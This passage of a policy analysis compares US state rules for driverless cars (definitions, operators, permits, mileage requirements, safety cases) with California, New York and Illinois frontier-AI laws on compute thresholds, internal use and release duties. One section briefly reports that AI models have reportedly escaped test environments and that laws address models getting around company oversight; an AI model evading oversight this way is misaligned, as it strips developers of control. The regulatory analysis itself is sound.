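The 2026 rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, keep that last point and cover cars "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at levels 3 to 5. They also let the department classify a car using any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's description.

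The 2012 wording is still in use, though. The DMV's 2026 definition drops the phrase about continuous supervision but begins by requiring that the car be capable of operating without active control or monitoring. The California Legislature's *AB 1777* (2026) also keeps the 2012 phrase and adds the SAE levels. A company could try Uber's argument again, but it would be much less likely to succeed.

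### Tesla and the boundary at level 2

Tesla treats its driver assistance as a level 2 system. On that view, owners can use it without the permits that Waymo needs.

Smith's contrast between Uber's and Tesla's language no longer holds. In the United States, Tesla sells its most advanced system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe, it renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, October 2026).

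California's DMV anticipated this problem. An early draft of its deployment rules would have banned companies from advertising a system as "self-driving" if a human still had to watch it, according to Automotive Fleet. In 2022 the department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and in December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's decision against the company. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot to market its cars in California and avoided a halt to its sales there (Insurance Journal, 2026). The DMV could win this advertising case without showing that the cars were autonomous, so the boundary at level 2 did not change.

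Tesla's ride service tests that boundary more directly. In 2025 the company began carrying paying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in the driver's seat supervising the driving system. It operated under a charter-carrier permit, the kind limousine companies use.

Tesla's ride service looks a lot like Uber's 2016 service, since a paid employee watches a car that the company hopes will eventually drive alone. Tesla can reply that the employee uses much the same system as its private customers, who need no permit. The 2026 rules let members of the public ride in an autonomous test vehicle only if the company charges no fee, so if Tesla's cars counted as test vehicles, it would have to stop charging or obtain permission to deploy them.

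The answer may depend on how the DMV reads "designed with the goal". The cars are probably covered if the phrase refers to what Tesla ultimately wants to build, but probably not if it refers to the feature as it works today. The rule's next sentence favors Tesla because its test is whether a feature meets the SAE levels "when engaged".

States have revised their wording repeatedly, but every version has kept the distinction between supervised and unsupervised driving, which is now nearly locked in. Legislators made this distinction when driver assistance meant parking aids and cruise control. It now favors companies whose systems do much more of the driving while a customer supervises. A good argument for it remains, because a supervising human can prevent crashes, though how much protection this gives depends on whether people keep watching.

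### Computing, cost and revenue

The frontier-AI laws mostly avoid Uber's argument because they define a model by the amount of computing used to train it, which a developer can estimate before training starts. New York's act also covers a company that has only begun to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing that the company "intends to use", according to the insurance publisher IRMI. An unfinished model is therefore covered from the start of training, much as a car "designed with the goal" of driving itself is covered before it can do so safely.

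Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the New York and California laws use the same two thresholds: 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for the developer. Both laws count revenue from the previous calendar year. New York includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

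Earlier bills used the cost of training instead of revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to models that needed more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's RAISE Act, before its 2026 amendment, used the same two thresholds. It treated a company as a large developer once the company had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

Cost shows how much money a company has committed to a model, but it falls as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour but only $97 million at $1.40. That price change alone would have taken the model outside SB 1047, even though the model was just as capable.

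Revenue is easier to check, because companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, but it is less useful for identifying a new company with rich investors and few customers. Such a company could train a very capable model and face only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report and reporting critical safety incidents. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, the heavier duties would begin in 2028. The first RAISE Act would have covered the company sooner, because it based coverage on spending.

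New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, which California's SB 53 does not.

### A worked example

Engineers often estimate the computing used in training with the formula C = 6ND:

- C is the number of operations.
- N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each piece of text.
- D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data.

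The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

A model with 10^12 active parameters, trained on 2×10^13 tokens, uses 6 × 10^12 × 2×10^13 = 1.2×10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model. A model with 4×10^11 active parameters, trained on 3×10^13 tokens, uses 7.2×10^25 operations, which is 28% below the 10^26 threshold, so the definition excludes it even though it was trained on 50% more data.

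The formula uses active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with two trillion parameters could have only 400 billion active ones, so its advertised size would not show whether the law covers it.

The estimate covers the original training run, but the statutes also count later changes. New York's total includes fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer therefore cannot keep a model below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

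Under the definition that IRMI sets out, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, this excludes a company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing. SB 1047 would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, counting a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

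### Capability that the threshold misses

Reinforcement learning makes the calculation less certain. The model writes many practice answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. It is not obvious whether writing the practice answers counts as training. Suppose that the smaller model in the example writes 10^13 tokens of them and then trains on them all once:

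| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2×10^25 |
| Writing the practice answers, at 2 operations per parameter and token | 0.8×10^25 |
| Training on them, at 6 operations per parameter and token | 2.4×10^25 |
| Total | 10.4×10^25 |

The total is 1.04×10^26 operations, just above the threshold, but without the operations for writing practice answers it is 9.6×10^25, just below it. New York's definition includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which suggests that all the steps count, but it does not mention practice answers. The state's new office could issue a regulation to settle whether writing them counts.

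Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a more serious problem. The smaller model can gain many of the larger one's abilities with far less computing, so it can be very capable and still stay below 10^26 operations. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. New York dropped that clause when it amended the act to match California's law, and the definition now counts only operations.

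The laws also leave out the computing a model does when people use it. Many models answer hard questions better when they can work longer before replying. A developer can let its model do a thousand times as much work on each question without adding to its training total. The model could then solve harder problems, including dangerous ones, but its legal status would not change.

The amount of computing used to train a model is still a useful way to decide which developers need attention. Developers can calculate it early, and using it leaves out most small companies and researchers. But it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

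### Who can change the numbers

From January 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the computing threshold. SB 53 instead requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

New York's new office does not clearly have the power to change the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds by rule, since both numbers are in the statute. An agency can usually interpret a statutory term, for example by defining what counts as computing for reinforcement learning, but it cannot replace a number the legislature chose.

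Nevada gave its DMV more freedom in one respect by letting it approve a new edition of SAE's standard without a new act. No standard for AI models has a comparable role in the state laws. New York requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but those standards do not determine which models the law covers.

### Four kinds of definition compared

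| Basis of the definition | Driverless cars | Frontier AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nevada's equipment list of 2011 | More than 10^26 training operations | Another design can give the same abilities |
| Capability | Driving without control or monitoring (Nevada 2013, California 2012) | Not used to decide which models are covered | Nobody knows what the product can do until someone tests it |
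| Company size | Not used in the Nevada and California definitions | Revenue above $500 million | Leaves out small companies with dangerous products |
| Outside standard | SAE levels 3 to 5 | Not used to decide which models are covered | A private body writes part of the law |

Capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it works badly as the only criterion. Uber could argue that its cars were not autonomous because they were not yet good enough. Similarly, an AI developer could argue that its model was not dangerous because no test had shown that it was. A definition based on design or computing power applies before anyone has evidence of what the system can do.

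New York considers a model's capabilities only after the model passes 10^26 operations. A large developer must then assess whether the model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds that the developer sets itself. The law does not require this assessment for a model below 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

California's 2026 driverless-car rules offer a possible remedy. The DMV can consider demonstrations and other regulators' findings when it decides whether a car meets the definition. A frontier-AI law could keep the computing threshold and let an agency add a smaller model when tests show that it matches a covered one. Companies would then be less certain which models the law covers, so the legislature would need to specify the tests and let developers contest the result.

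## The human driver that the early laws assumed

The early definitions described cars that could drive without a person, but most of the rules based on them concerned what a person in the car would need. Under California's SB 1298, a manufacturer had to certify before deploying a car that it had a switch the operator could easily reach to turn the system on and off, an indicator in the cabin that showed when the system was driving, and a way to warn the operator if the system failed. The operator also had to be able to take over in several ways, including by using the brake, the accelerator pedal or the steering wheel.

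The act defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Nevada DMV's *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) used only the second test, so whoever engaged the technology was the car's operator, and its driver under traffic law, even if that person was not in the car.

Officials in both states had therefore thought about empty cars, but they seem to have pictured an owner who presses a button and sends the car off. A robotaxi has no such person. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, a passenger may summon a car or enter a destination but does not engage the technology. Under the same rules, a "driver" is only someone who controls the car when it is not driving itself. That probably leaves the company as the robotaxi's operator. California's 2012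 definition is still in the statute word for word, but it has only partly worked, because the state needed another act before police could use it against an empty car.

### Switches, indicators and pedals

| California's 2012 requirement | Nevada's current statute | California's current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Switch within the operator's reach | Only below level 4 | Every deployed car |
| Indicator in the cabin | Only below level 4 | Every deployed car |
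| Warning of a failure, then takeover or a full stop | Warning below level 4, safe stop at levels 4 and 5 | Every deployed car |
| Takeover by brake, pedal or wheel | No such rule | Every deployed car |

Nevada made its equipment rules depend on whether the car needs a person. Under its 2012 regulation, a car already had to let the operator take over with the brake, accelerator pedal and steering wheel only if the operator had to be in the car. In 2017, the legislature revised the rules to require the switch, indicator and warning only in cars below level 4. A level 4 or 5 car must instead be able to reach a reasonably safe state by itself if its driving system fails.

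California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* still makes every applicant certify each item on the state's 2012 list. Yet the same rules allow cars with no steering wheel or pedals, if they meet federal standards or have an exemption. The maker of such a car would have to certify that an operator can take control in multiple ways. It could argue that the wheel and pedals in the statute are only examples and that a remote command is enough. A company that converts an ordinary car wouldn't need that argument, so the takeover rule still slightly favors converted cars over purpose-built ones.

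Equipment that legislators wanted for a driver can now also help a fire crew clear a street. AB 1777, which California passed in 2024, covers cars with controls that let someone inside move them. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), the manufacturer must let police and firefighters use those controls in an emergency and must train them to do so.

Emergency crews need the company's help because the person who can move a driverless car may be in a distant control room. During a San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, the California Assembly Transportation Committee reported. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 1, 2026, AB 1777 has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars away from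 an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message.

### Nevada's license for people who would not drive

The original wording of Nevada's law, in Justia's *NRS 482A.200* (2014), required the state's special license endorsement to recognize that "a person is not required to actively drive an autonomous vehicle". The state's DMV called this the G endorsement and charged $5 for it. Applicants had to acknowledge that traffic laws still applied to them.

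The endorsement went unused. Test drivers did not need it, and no company was selling self-driving cars to the public, so it is hard to see who would have had a reason to get one. In 2017 the legislature replaced the text of the endorsement section. Under the new text, no state traffic law requires a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while the system is driving.

Nevada's first test rules assumed even more human attention. They required two trained, licensed people in each test car, both watching for faults, unless the DMV approved something else. The current statute requires one person in cars below level 4 and nobody in cars above it. The Nevada Legislative Counsel Bureau's *LCB Draft of Proposed Regulation R134-15* would have created a restricted license for people physically unable to drive a conventional car, though even they would have operated the test car "through the use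 of active control".

California now requires a valid driver's license for both remote drivers, who steer or brake a car from a distance, and remote assistants, who advise the driving system when it meets a situation it cannot handle. The DMV has confirmed to the Assembly committee that a foreign license counts, so companies can employ these workers abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow federal limits on working hours. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limits, although California taxi drivers may not drive more than 12 hours in 24 without a long break.

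### A ticket for an empty car

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that they could not write a ticket because there was no human driver. AB 1777 had become law on September 27, 2024, but its remedy had not yet taken effect.

That remedy is a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which an officer addresses to the manufacturer. The procedure has four steps:

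1. The officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the license plate, and confirms that the driving system was engaged.
2. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. In other cases, the officer sends it to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
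3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.
4. The DMV can ask for sensor data and video. It then investigates and decides what the company must fix, according to a department statement in The Washington Times (2026).

Under the statute, the 72 hours start when the officer issues the notice, but the DMV may set a different limit. The DMV chose to start them at receipt, which gives a company more time if the notice is left in an empty car.

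The Assembly committee criticized the procedure because police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. This is true of traffic stops, though the regulation requires a copy in other cases. After a stop, the DMV may therefore depend on the company to report its own violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns companies that they can lose a permit for filing late, but the department can't enforce this unless it learns that the notice exists.

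The notice carries no fine. An earlier version of the bill would have made manufacturers liable for the violations themselves. The Judicial Council of California, the state courts' policymaking body, opposed it in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended July 1, 2024* (2024). Under the final act, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice. Phil Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company and that what happens after the citation is what matters.

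Police could start issuing notices on July 1, 2026, according to both the regulation and the DMV's memo to manufacturers. By then, California's rules had allowed driverless cars for more than eight years. Other sources give earlier dates. Counsel Stack's *California § 38752* (2026) says the section took effect on January 1, 2025, but adds that it was only "conditionally operative". The act suspended the section until the DMV issued regulations, which it did on April 28, 2026, so the Assembly committee's date of January 1, 2026 must be wrong.

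### Who counts as the operator

Other states avoided part of this problem by redefining the operator. Texas made the owner of the driving system the operator in Senate Bill 2205 (2017), and Florida made the system itself the operator in House Bill 311 (2019).

| Rule | Operator while the car drives itself | Who can answer for a traffic violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2012 | Person who engages the system | That person, if police can identify one |
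| California, 2012 | Person in the driver's seat, or else whoever engages the system | Unclear for a robotaxi |
| Nevada, 2017 | Nobody named, but the system counts as performing the driver's physical acts | Not settled by that section |
| Texas, 2017 | Owner of the driving system | The owner, usually a company |
| Florida, 2019 | The driving system | Another rule has to name someone |

The Texas version is the most useful to a police officer, because an owner can receive a ticket and pay it. It applies only to traffic and vehicle laws, so it does not decide who compensates an injured person. Florida's version makes clear that a car needs no human driver, but software cannot pay a fine or appear in court. California has reached a similar result to Texas by sending its notices to the manufacturer, without changing its definition of the operator.

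### Insurance, crash data and converted cars

California's $5 million requirement applies to both testing and deployment, and the amount has not changed since 2012. It is in addition to the ordinary insurance a vehicle's owner must carry, and it does not cap what a court can award.

The amount, however, is $5 million regardless of fleet size, which comes to $1 million per car for a company with five cars and $5,000 per car for one with 1,000. Nevada's 2012 rules scaled with fleet size, requiring a bond of $1 million for up to five test cars, $2 million for six to ten and $3 million for more. The next year, Nevada's legislature introduced an insurance requirement for testing, which is now a flat $5 million. The flat amount is simpler, and it is stricter for small companies, but a scale that kept rising past ten cars would have suited today's fleets better.

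California's 2026 rules also keep the data recorder requirement. Nevada's 2012 regulation and California's SB 1298 describe the recorder in almost the same words, as a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision in a form nobody can alter and keeps it for three years. The 2026 rules let the DMV ask for camera footage and the system's steering and braking commands. Nevada's current statute no longer mentions a recorder.

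The required 30-second recording can end at the collision, which makes sense if the only question is who caused the collision. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The most serious question was what the car did after the impact, which the required recording does not have to cover. The requirement also doesn't apply when a car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

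Nevada, like Florida, protects the original carmaker from liability if another firm converts its car and a defect in the conversion injures someone. The carmaker remains liable for defects already in the car. In 2017 Nevada extended similar protection to developers of driving systems when someone modifies their system without permission. Because the protection has stayed in force and expanded, "held up" is the closest verdict, though only lawsuits can show how well it works. An injured person may have trouble proving whether the fault lay in the car or the conversion.

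SB 1298 contains no such shield but treats the firm that converts a car as the manufacturer, so that firm must obtain the insurance, make the certifications and apply for permission. This rule has also held up, and it makes clear who is responsible for a changed product.

### Release, modification and research by AI models

The state AI laws make similar assumptions. The first is that the main risk begins when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a company deploys a model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A company that uses a powerful model only internally never has to publish a report on it.

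The act requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, which requires the framework to cover internal use but doesn't require a transparency report until the developer releases the model. Illinois's yearly audits could add an outside check on whether a company follows its framework.

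California was stricter with car companies in that SB 1298 regulated even cars that only employees drove, because other people shared the road with them. An internal AI model may be more like a car on a private track, but not if it can reach the internet or escape its test environment, as the governor's office says models have done.

The second assumption is that a model is a fairly finished product. SB 53 does require a new transparency report for a substantially modified model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. California's driverless-car rules are more specific and list seven changes that need fresh approval, including new areas and different hours. An increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour is also on the list, so a company could go from 35 to 50 without a new application.

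That list omits changes to the driving software. A company could replace much of the software and keep its approval if none of the seven items changed. An AI law that copied the list would therefore miss the changes that matter most, such as further training that gives a model new abilities. A better trigger would be the result of a fixed set of capability tests, repeated after each major round of training.

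Responsibility is even harder to assign when someone else modifies the system. California's driverless-car law makes whoever converts an ordinary car into a driverless one responsible for it, but the state AI laws probably do not cover a firm that uses a little extra training to strip the safeguards from another company's frontier model. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI, perhaps only for changes that weaken safeguards or add dangerous abilities, so that it does not burden every small firm that adapts a model.

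The third assumption is that people do the development work. SB 53's whistleblower rules, for example, protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but these employees can report only what they see. If a developer hands more of its research to its own models, its employees will see less of the work directly, and a law that relies on them to notice problems will be weaker.

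Handing research to models would also make internal use more important, because an unreleased model could help build its successor before the public knew that either existed. SB 53 already requires a large developer's framework to cover a review of safeguards before the company uses a model extensively in-house. Legislators could require a report at that point as well as at release. The earlier report should probably be confidential, since details of an unreleased model could help competitors or thieves.

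## Testing and permission before deployment

Under California's 2012 driverless-car act, a company cannot put a driverless car into general use until its testing satisfies the DMV that the car is safe. None of the three state frontier-AI laws gives an official a similar power to refuse a model. How much this difference matters depends on what the DMV examines before it approves a car, and until 2026 it relied mostly on the company's own account.

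### California's three permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Deployment means selling or leasing the cars, charging for rides or deliveries, or letting the public operate them. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the rules for all three as they stood before the 2026 overhaul.

To test with a driver, a company paid $3,600 for up to ten cars and 20 drivers and gave proof of its $5 million in coverage. It certified that each test driver had held a license for three years, had a nearly clean record and had finished the company's own training course. Before testing on public roads, it had to try the cars in controlled conditions as close as practicable to those it expected on the road, and decide for itself that they were safe. The DMV then had ten days to tell the company whether its application was complete.

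To test without a driver, the company also had to tell local authorities which roads it would use, when, and with how many cars. It had to certify that the cars were at SAE level 4 or 5 and that a remote operator could talk to anyone inside. Police and fire crews received a plan that explained how to tell whether a car was driving itself and how to get it off the road. The rules set no minimum number of test miles and did not require the company to have tested with a driver on public roads first.

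Before deployment, the company had to describe the car's operational design domain and certify that it had designed the car not to drive itself outside that domain. It had to summarize its testing there, including the total miles, the methods, and the cause of each collision that hurt someone or did more than $1,000 of damage. It also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was "satisfied" that they were safe to deploy.

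| Permit | What the company supplied | What the DMV could check without relying on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | List of cars and drivers, training outline, its own judgment that the cars were safe | Insurance, drivers' license records |
| Testing without a driver | Certifications about the car, plan for emergency crews | Insurance, notice to local authorities, any federal exemption |
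| Deployment | More certifications, summary of tests and collisions | Insurance, any federal exemption or recall |

This permit system relied on self-certification. Unlike in the federal system, an official had to agree before a company could go ahead, but the rules required the DMV to decide "based on the submitted information and certifications". The company signed its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV could suspend a permit at once if the company had misrepresented anything about safety. These penalties strongly discouraged lying but did little about honest mistakes a company made about its car.

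### The outside test that California dropped

The DMV had first proposed something much stricter. Under the California DMV draft of December 2015, an independent organization would have had to test a car on the road before the manufacturer could apply for deployment:

1. The manufacturer chose the testing organization. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the tester could not have helped to design the technology.
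2. The manufacturer handed over its own test data, including miles driven and the times when the system had failed to complete a driving task.
3. From then on, it could not change the driving technology except to correct faults that the tester found.
4. The tester drove the car on California roads in the traffic, light and weather it would meet in service, and could move dangerous maneuvers off public roads.
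5. A single "critical driving error", such as forcing a pedestrian to take evasive action, ended the test. The manufacturer had to fix the fault and repeat everything, including the parts the car had already passed.

A company would have needed a new test report whenever it opened a new area, gave the car a new driving skill or lifted a restriction. The application fee would have been $33,000 to $50,000, at least ten times the $3,275 that the DMV eventually charged.

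The draft also required a licensed driver in every car. According to the California DMV summary, this person would have had to hold a special certificate, monitor the car at all times, and take responsibility for its traffic violations. The department excluded cars that could drive with nobody inside until manufacturers had more experience testing them. Deployment permits would have lasted three years, and companies could have leased their cars to the public but not sold them.

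The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Calif. sets self-driven car rules in draft* (2015) reported that Google, which wanted to offer cars without steering wheels or pedals, expressed "grave disappointment". Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, objected that the driver rule excluded people who need to get around but cannot drive, according to ITS International's *California self-driving car rules ‘perplexing’* (2015). This was a good objection, since a blind person gains little from a self-driving car that needs a licensed driver.

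R Street Institute's *California gets it very wrong on self-driving cars* criticized the outside test for going far beyond what the state required of other vehicles. That is true, but the software also replaces the driver, and an outside test looks quite ordinary next to California's requirement that new drivers pass a road test with an examiner in the car.

By September 2016 the California DMV had dropped both requirements. Its new draft allowed cars with no driver and replaced the outside test with the manufacturer's own certification that its car complied with NHTSA's new guidance on automated vehicles. The manufacturer would also send the state a copy of its safety assessment letter to NHTSA. Before deploying driverless cars, a company would need a permit to test them and would have to certify that it had dealt with the causes of its reported disengagements. The crash recorder would have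 to run for at least five seconds after a collision or until the car stopped.

Industry was still unhappy. David Strickland, who led a coalition that included Google, Ford, Lyft, Uber and Volvo, warned that California's approach "could greatly delay the benefits" of self-driving cars, Fortune (2016) reported. The 2018 rules dropped the requirements for an earlier driverless testing permit and for the recording after a collision. They also stopped requiring companies to send a safety assessment unless they had already published one.

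| Condition for deployment | 2015 draft | 2016 draft | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed driver in the car | Always | Only if the car needs one | Only if the car needs one | Only if the car needs one |
| Outside driving test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driverless testing first | Driverless cars excluded | Yes, for driverless cars | No | Yes, for driverless cars |
| Account of how the company manages safety | Certified safety plan | Letter to NHTSA | Only if already public | Safety case |

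California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains why the department dropped the outside test. After two workshops, the department concluded that it could not develop pass/fail criteria for every tester to use, so different testers would reach inconsistent results. This was a real problem, but dropping the test did not solve it, because each company then applied its own criteria to its own car, which left at least as much room for inconsistency.

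### The mileage rules of 2026

In April 2026 the DMV made the order of the stages compulsory and attached a number to each. As the California DMV announcement explains, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment. Light vehicles need 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy ones, above 10,000 pounds, need 500,000. The law firm Covington gives the totals:

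| Miles before driverless deployment | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Of which in California | All | At least 200,000 |

The concession on location applies only to heavy vehicles. Under the December 2025 draft (California DMV, 2025), a truck developer could drive in other states up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required with a safety driver, which is consistent with Covington's total. Those miles must come from the same or a comparable operational design domain. Under California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "comparable" means similar roads, speeds, lane use, climate and signs, and the department will judge the evidence itself. The developer must also give the department data on crashes, system failures and hard braking from those miles. The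 concession helps companies that already run trucks elsewhere, which is reasonable because California had until then barred them from testing heavy trucks on its own roads.

The December draft set lower figures in two cases. A low-speed shuttle needed 10,000 miles with a driver. A company that wanted to extend an existing driverless testing permit, for example to new areas, needed another 25,000 miles for ordinary light vehicles or 250,000 for heavy ones.

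### What clean miles can prove

Suppose a car has a fixed chance p of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np). To find the 95% upper bound on p, we look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For n = 50,000, it gives an upper limit of 0.00006 deaths per mile, or 6,000 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. So 50,000 miles without a death rule out only a car more than about 5,500 times as deadly as a human driver.

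| Miles without a death | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 times |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,750 times |
| 500,000 | 600 | 550 times |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 275 times |
| 275,000,000 | 1.09 | The same |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

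Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, but 50,000 is still too few. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. At ten times that rate, a car would average 0.95 crashes in 50,000 miles and have about a 39% chance (e^(−0.95)) of having none.

These calculations also overstate how informative the test is. They assume that the car stays the same for the whole distance, but companies keep changing the software. During the first 50,000 miles, a safety driver is there to prevent crashes, so a clean record is partly due to the driver. The rule also does not require a clean record. The company reports its crashes and failures, and the DMV decides how to interpret them.

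The mileage rule can screen out a car that is plainly not ready. If a system needs a human to step in once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about 50 cases for engineers and officials to study. The rule also stops a company from testing a car only on a private track before putting it on the road empty, which the 2018 rules allowed.

Realistically, only commercial service can produce evidence about deaths. In 2025, Waymo was providing about a million trips a month in California. At that pace, and assuming an average trip of five miles, reaching 275 million miles would take about four and a half years. A regulator that required this evidence before deployment would never get it, so it has to approve the first cars on some other basis.

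### Why the DMV added safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the 2026 rules, a manufacturer must describe its safety case when it applies for a permit, including the first permit to test with a driver. The December draft lists 14 elements, including the vehicle's design, remote operations, cybersecurity and what the company does after a crash. The case must cover malfunctions and also dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation.

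This approach improves on mileage because a company can break one untestable claim into several testable ones. Suppose it claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps into the road at night. At 35 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 28 meters to stop. The company has to show that the sensors detect a person from farther away, say 40 meters, and that the software reacts in time. It can test detection on a closed track. If it runs 300 trials without a miss, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate in those conditions is below 1%.

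If two sensors each miss fewer than 1% of pedestrians, and their failures are independent, both should miss the same person less than once in 10,000 times. But fog could blind both sensors at once, so their failures may not be independent. Much of the work in reviewing a safety case is finding assumptions like this one, which no number of miles driven in easy conditions would expose.

Because no single standard covers the safety of driving systems, the DMV lets companies choose their methods as long as they explain them. In response to industry comments, it also weakened the safety case requirement in two ways. Companies must describe how their evidence supports the argument in their safety case, but they don't have to submit all the evidence. The DMV also dropped its proposal that companies report important changes to the safety case within ten business days, so it will see a new description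 only when a company next applies for something or when the department asks.

Still, this review is much more demanding than the old one. For almost a decade NHTSA has encouraged companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, and Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them. The DMV will judge the substance of a safety case and may bring in outside experts, who must keep it confidential. They will read the company's argument about the car, though in 2015 the DMV wanted outsiders to test the car itself.

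As under the 2012 act, a company must still satisfy the DMV through testing to get a deployment permit. Since April, the rules have specified that the car must not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury, but they do not define that phrase. Some discretion is unavoidable, but two equally careful applicants could get different decisions. The DMV cited the same kind of inconsistency as its reason for dropping the outside test.

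### What AI developers must do before a release

Frontier developers do not need a permit to release a model in California, New York or Illinois. Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois act, their main duty at that point is to publish the transparency report before or at the same time as the release.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists what the report must contain in Illinois, whose act closely follows California's. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and what it did to follow its own framework. It does not have to hire outside evaluators. It can publish the report at the same time as the model, so nobody outside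 the company needs to have read the report before the public can use the model.

| | Driverless car in California, 2026 | Frontier model under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount of testing | 50,000 or 500,000 miles per stage | None |
| Who sets the standard for safety | DMV, as "unreasonable risk" | Developer, in its framework |
| Who receives the evidence first | DMV, before deployment | Possibly nobody until release |
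| Who can stop the first release | DMV | Only the developer |

New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment removed the ban. The wording was close to California's new standard for cars, except that no New York agency had to approve a model. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state could have challenged that judgment only afterwards, in court. The ban would still have given a cautious employee a legal argument for delay.

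Illinois has a filing requirement that resembles a permit. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its fees. But the statement covers only the company's identity, ownership, Illinois locations and contacts, not the safety of its models.

### Whether Illinois's audits test the model

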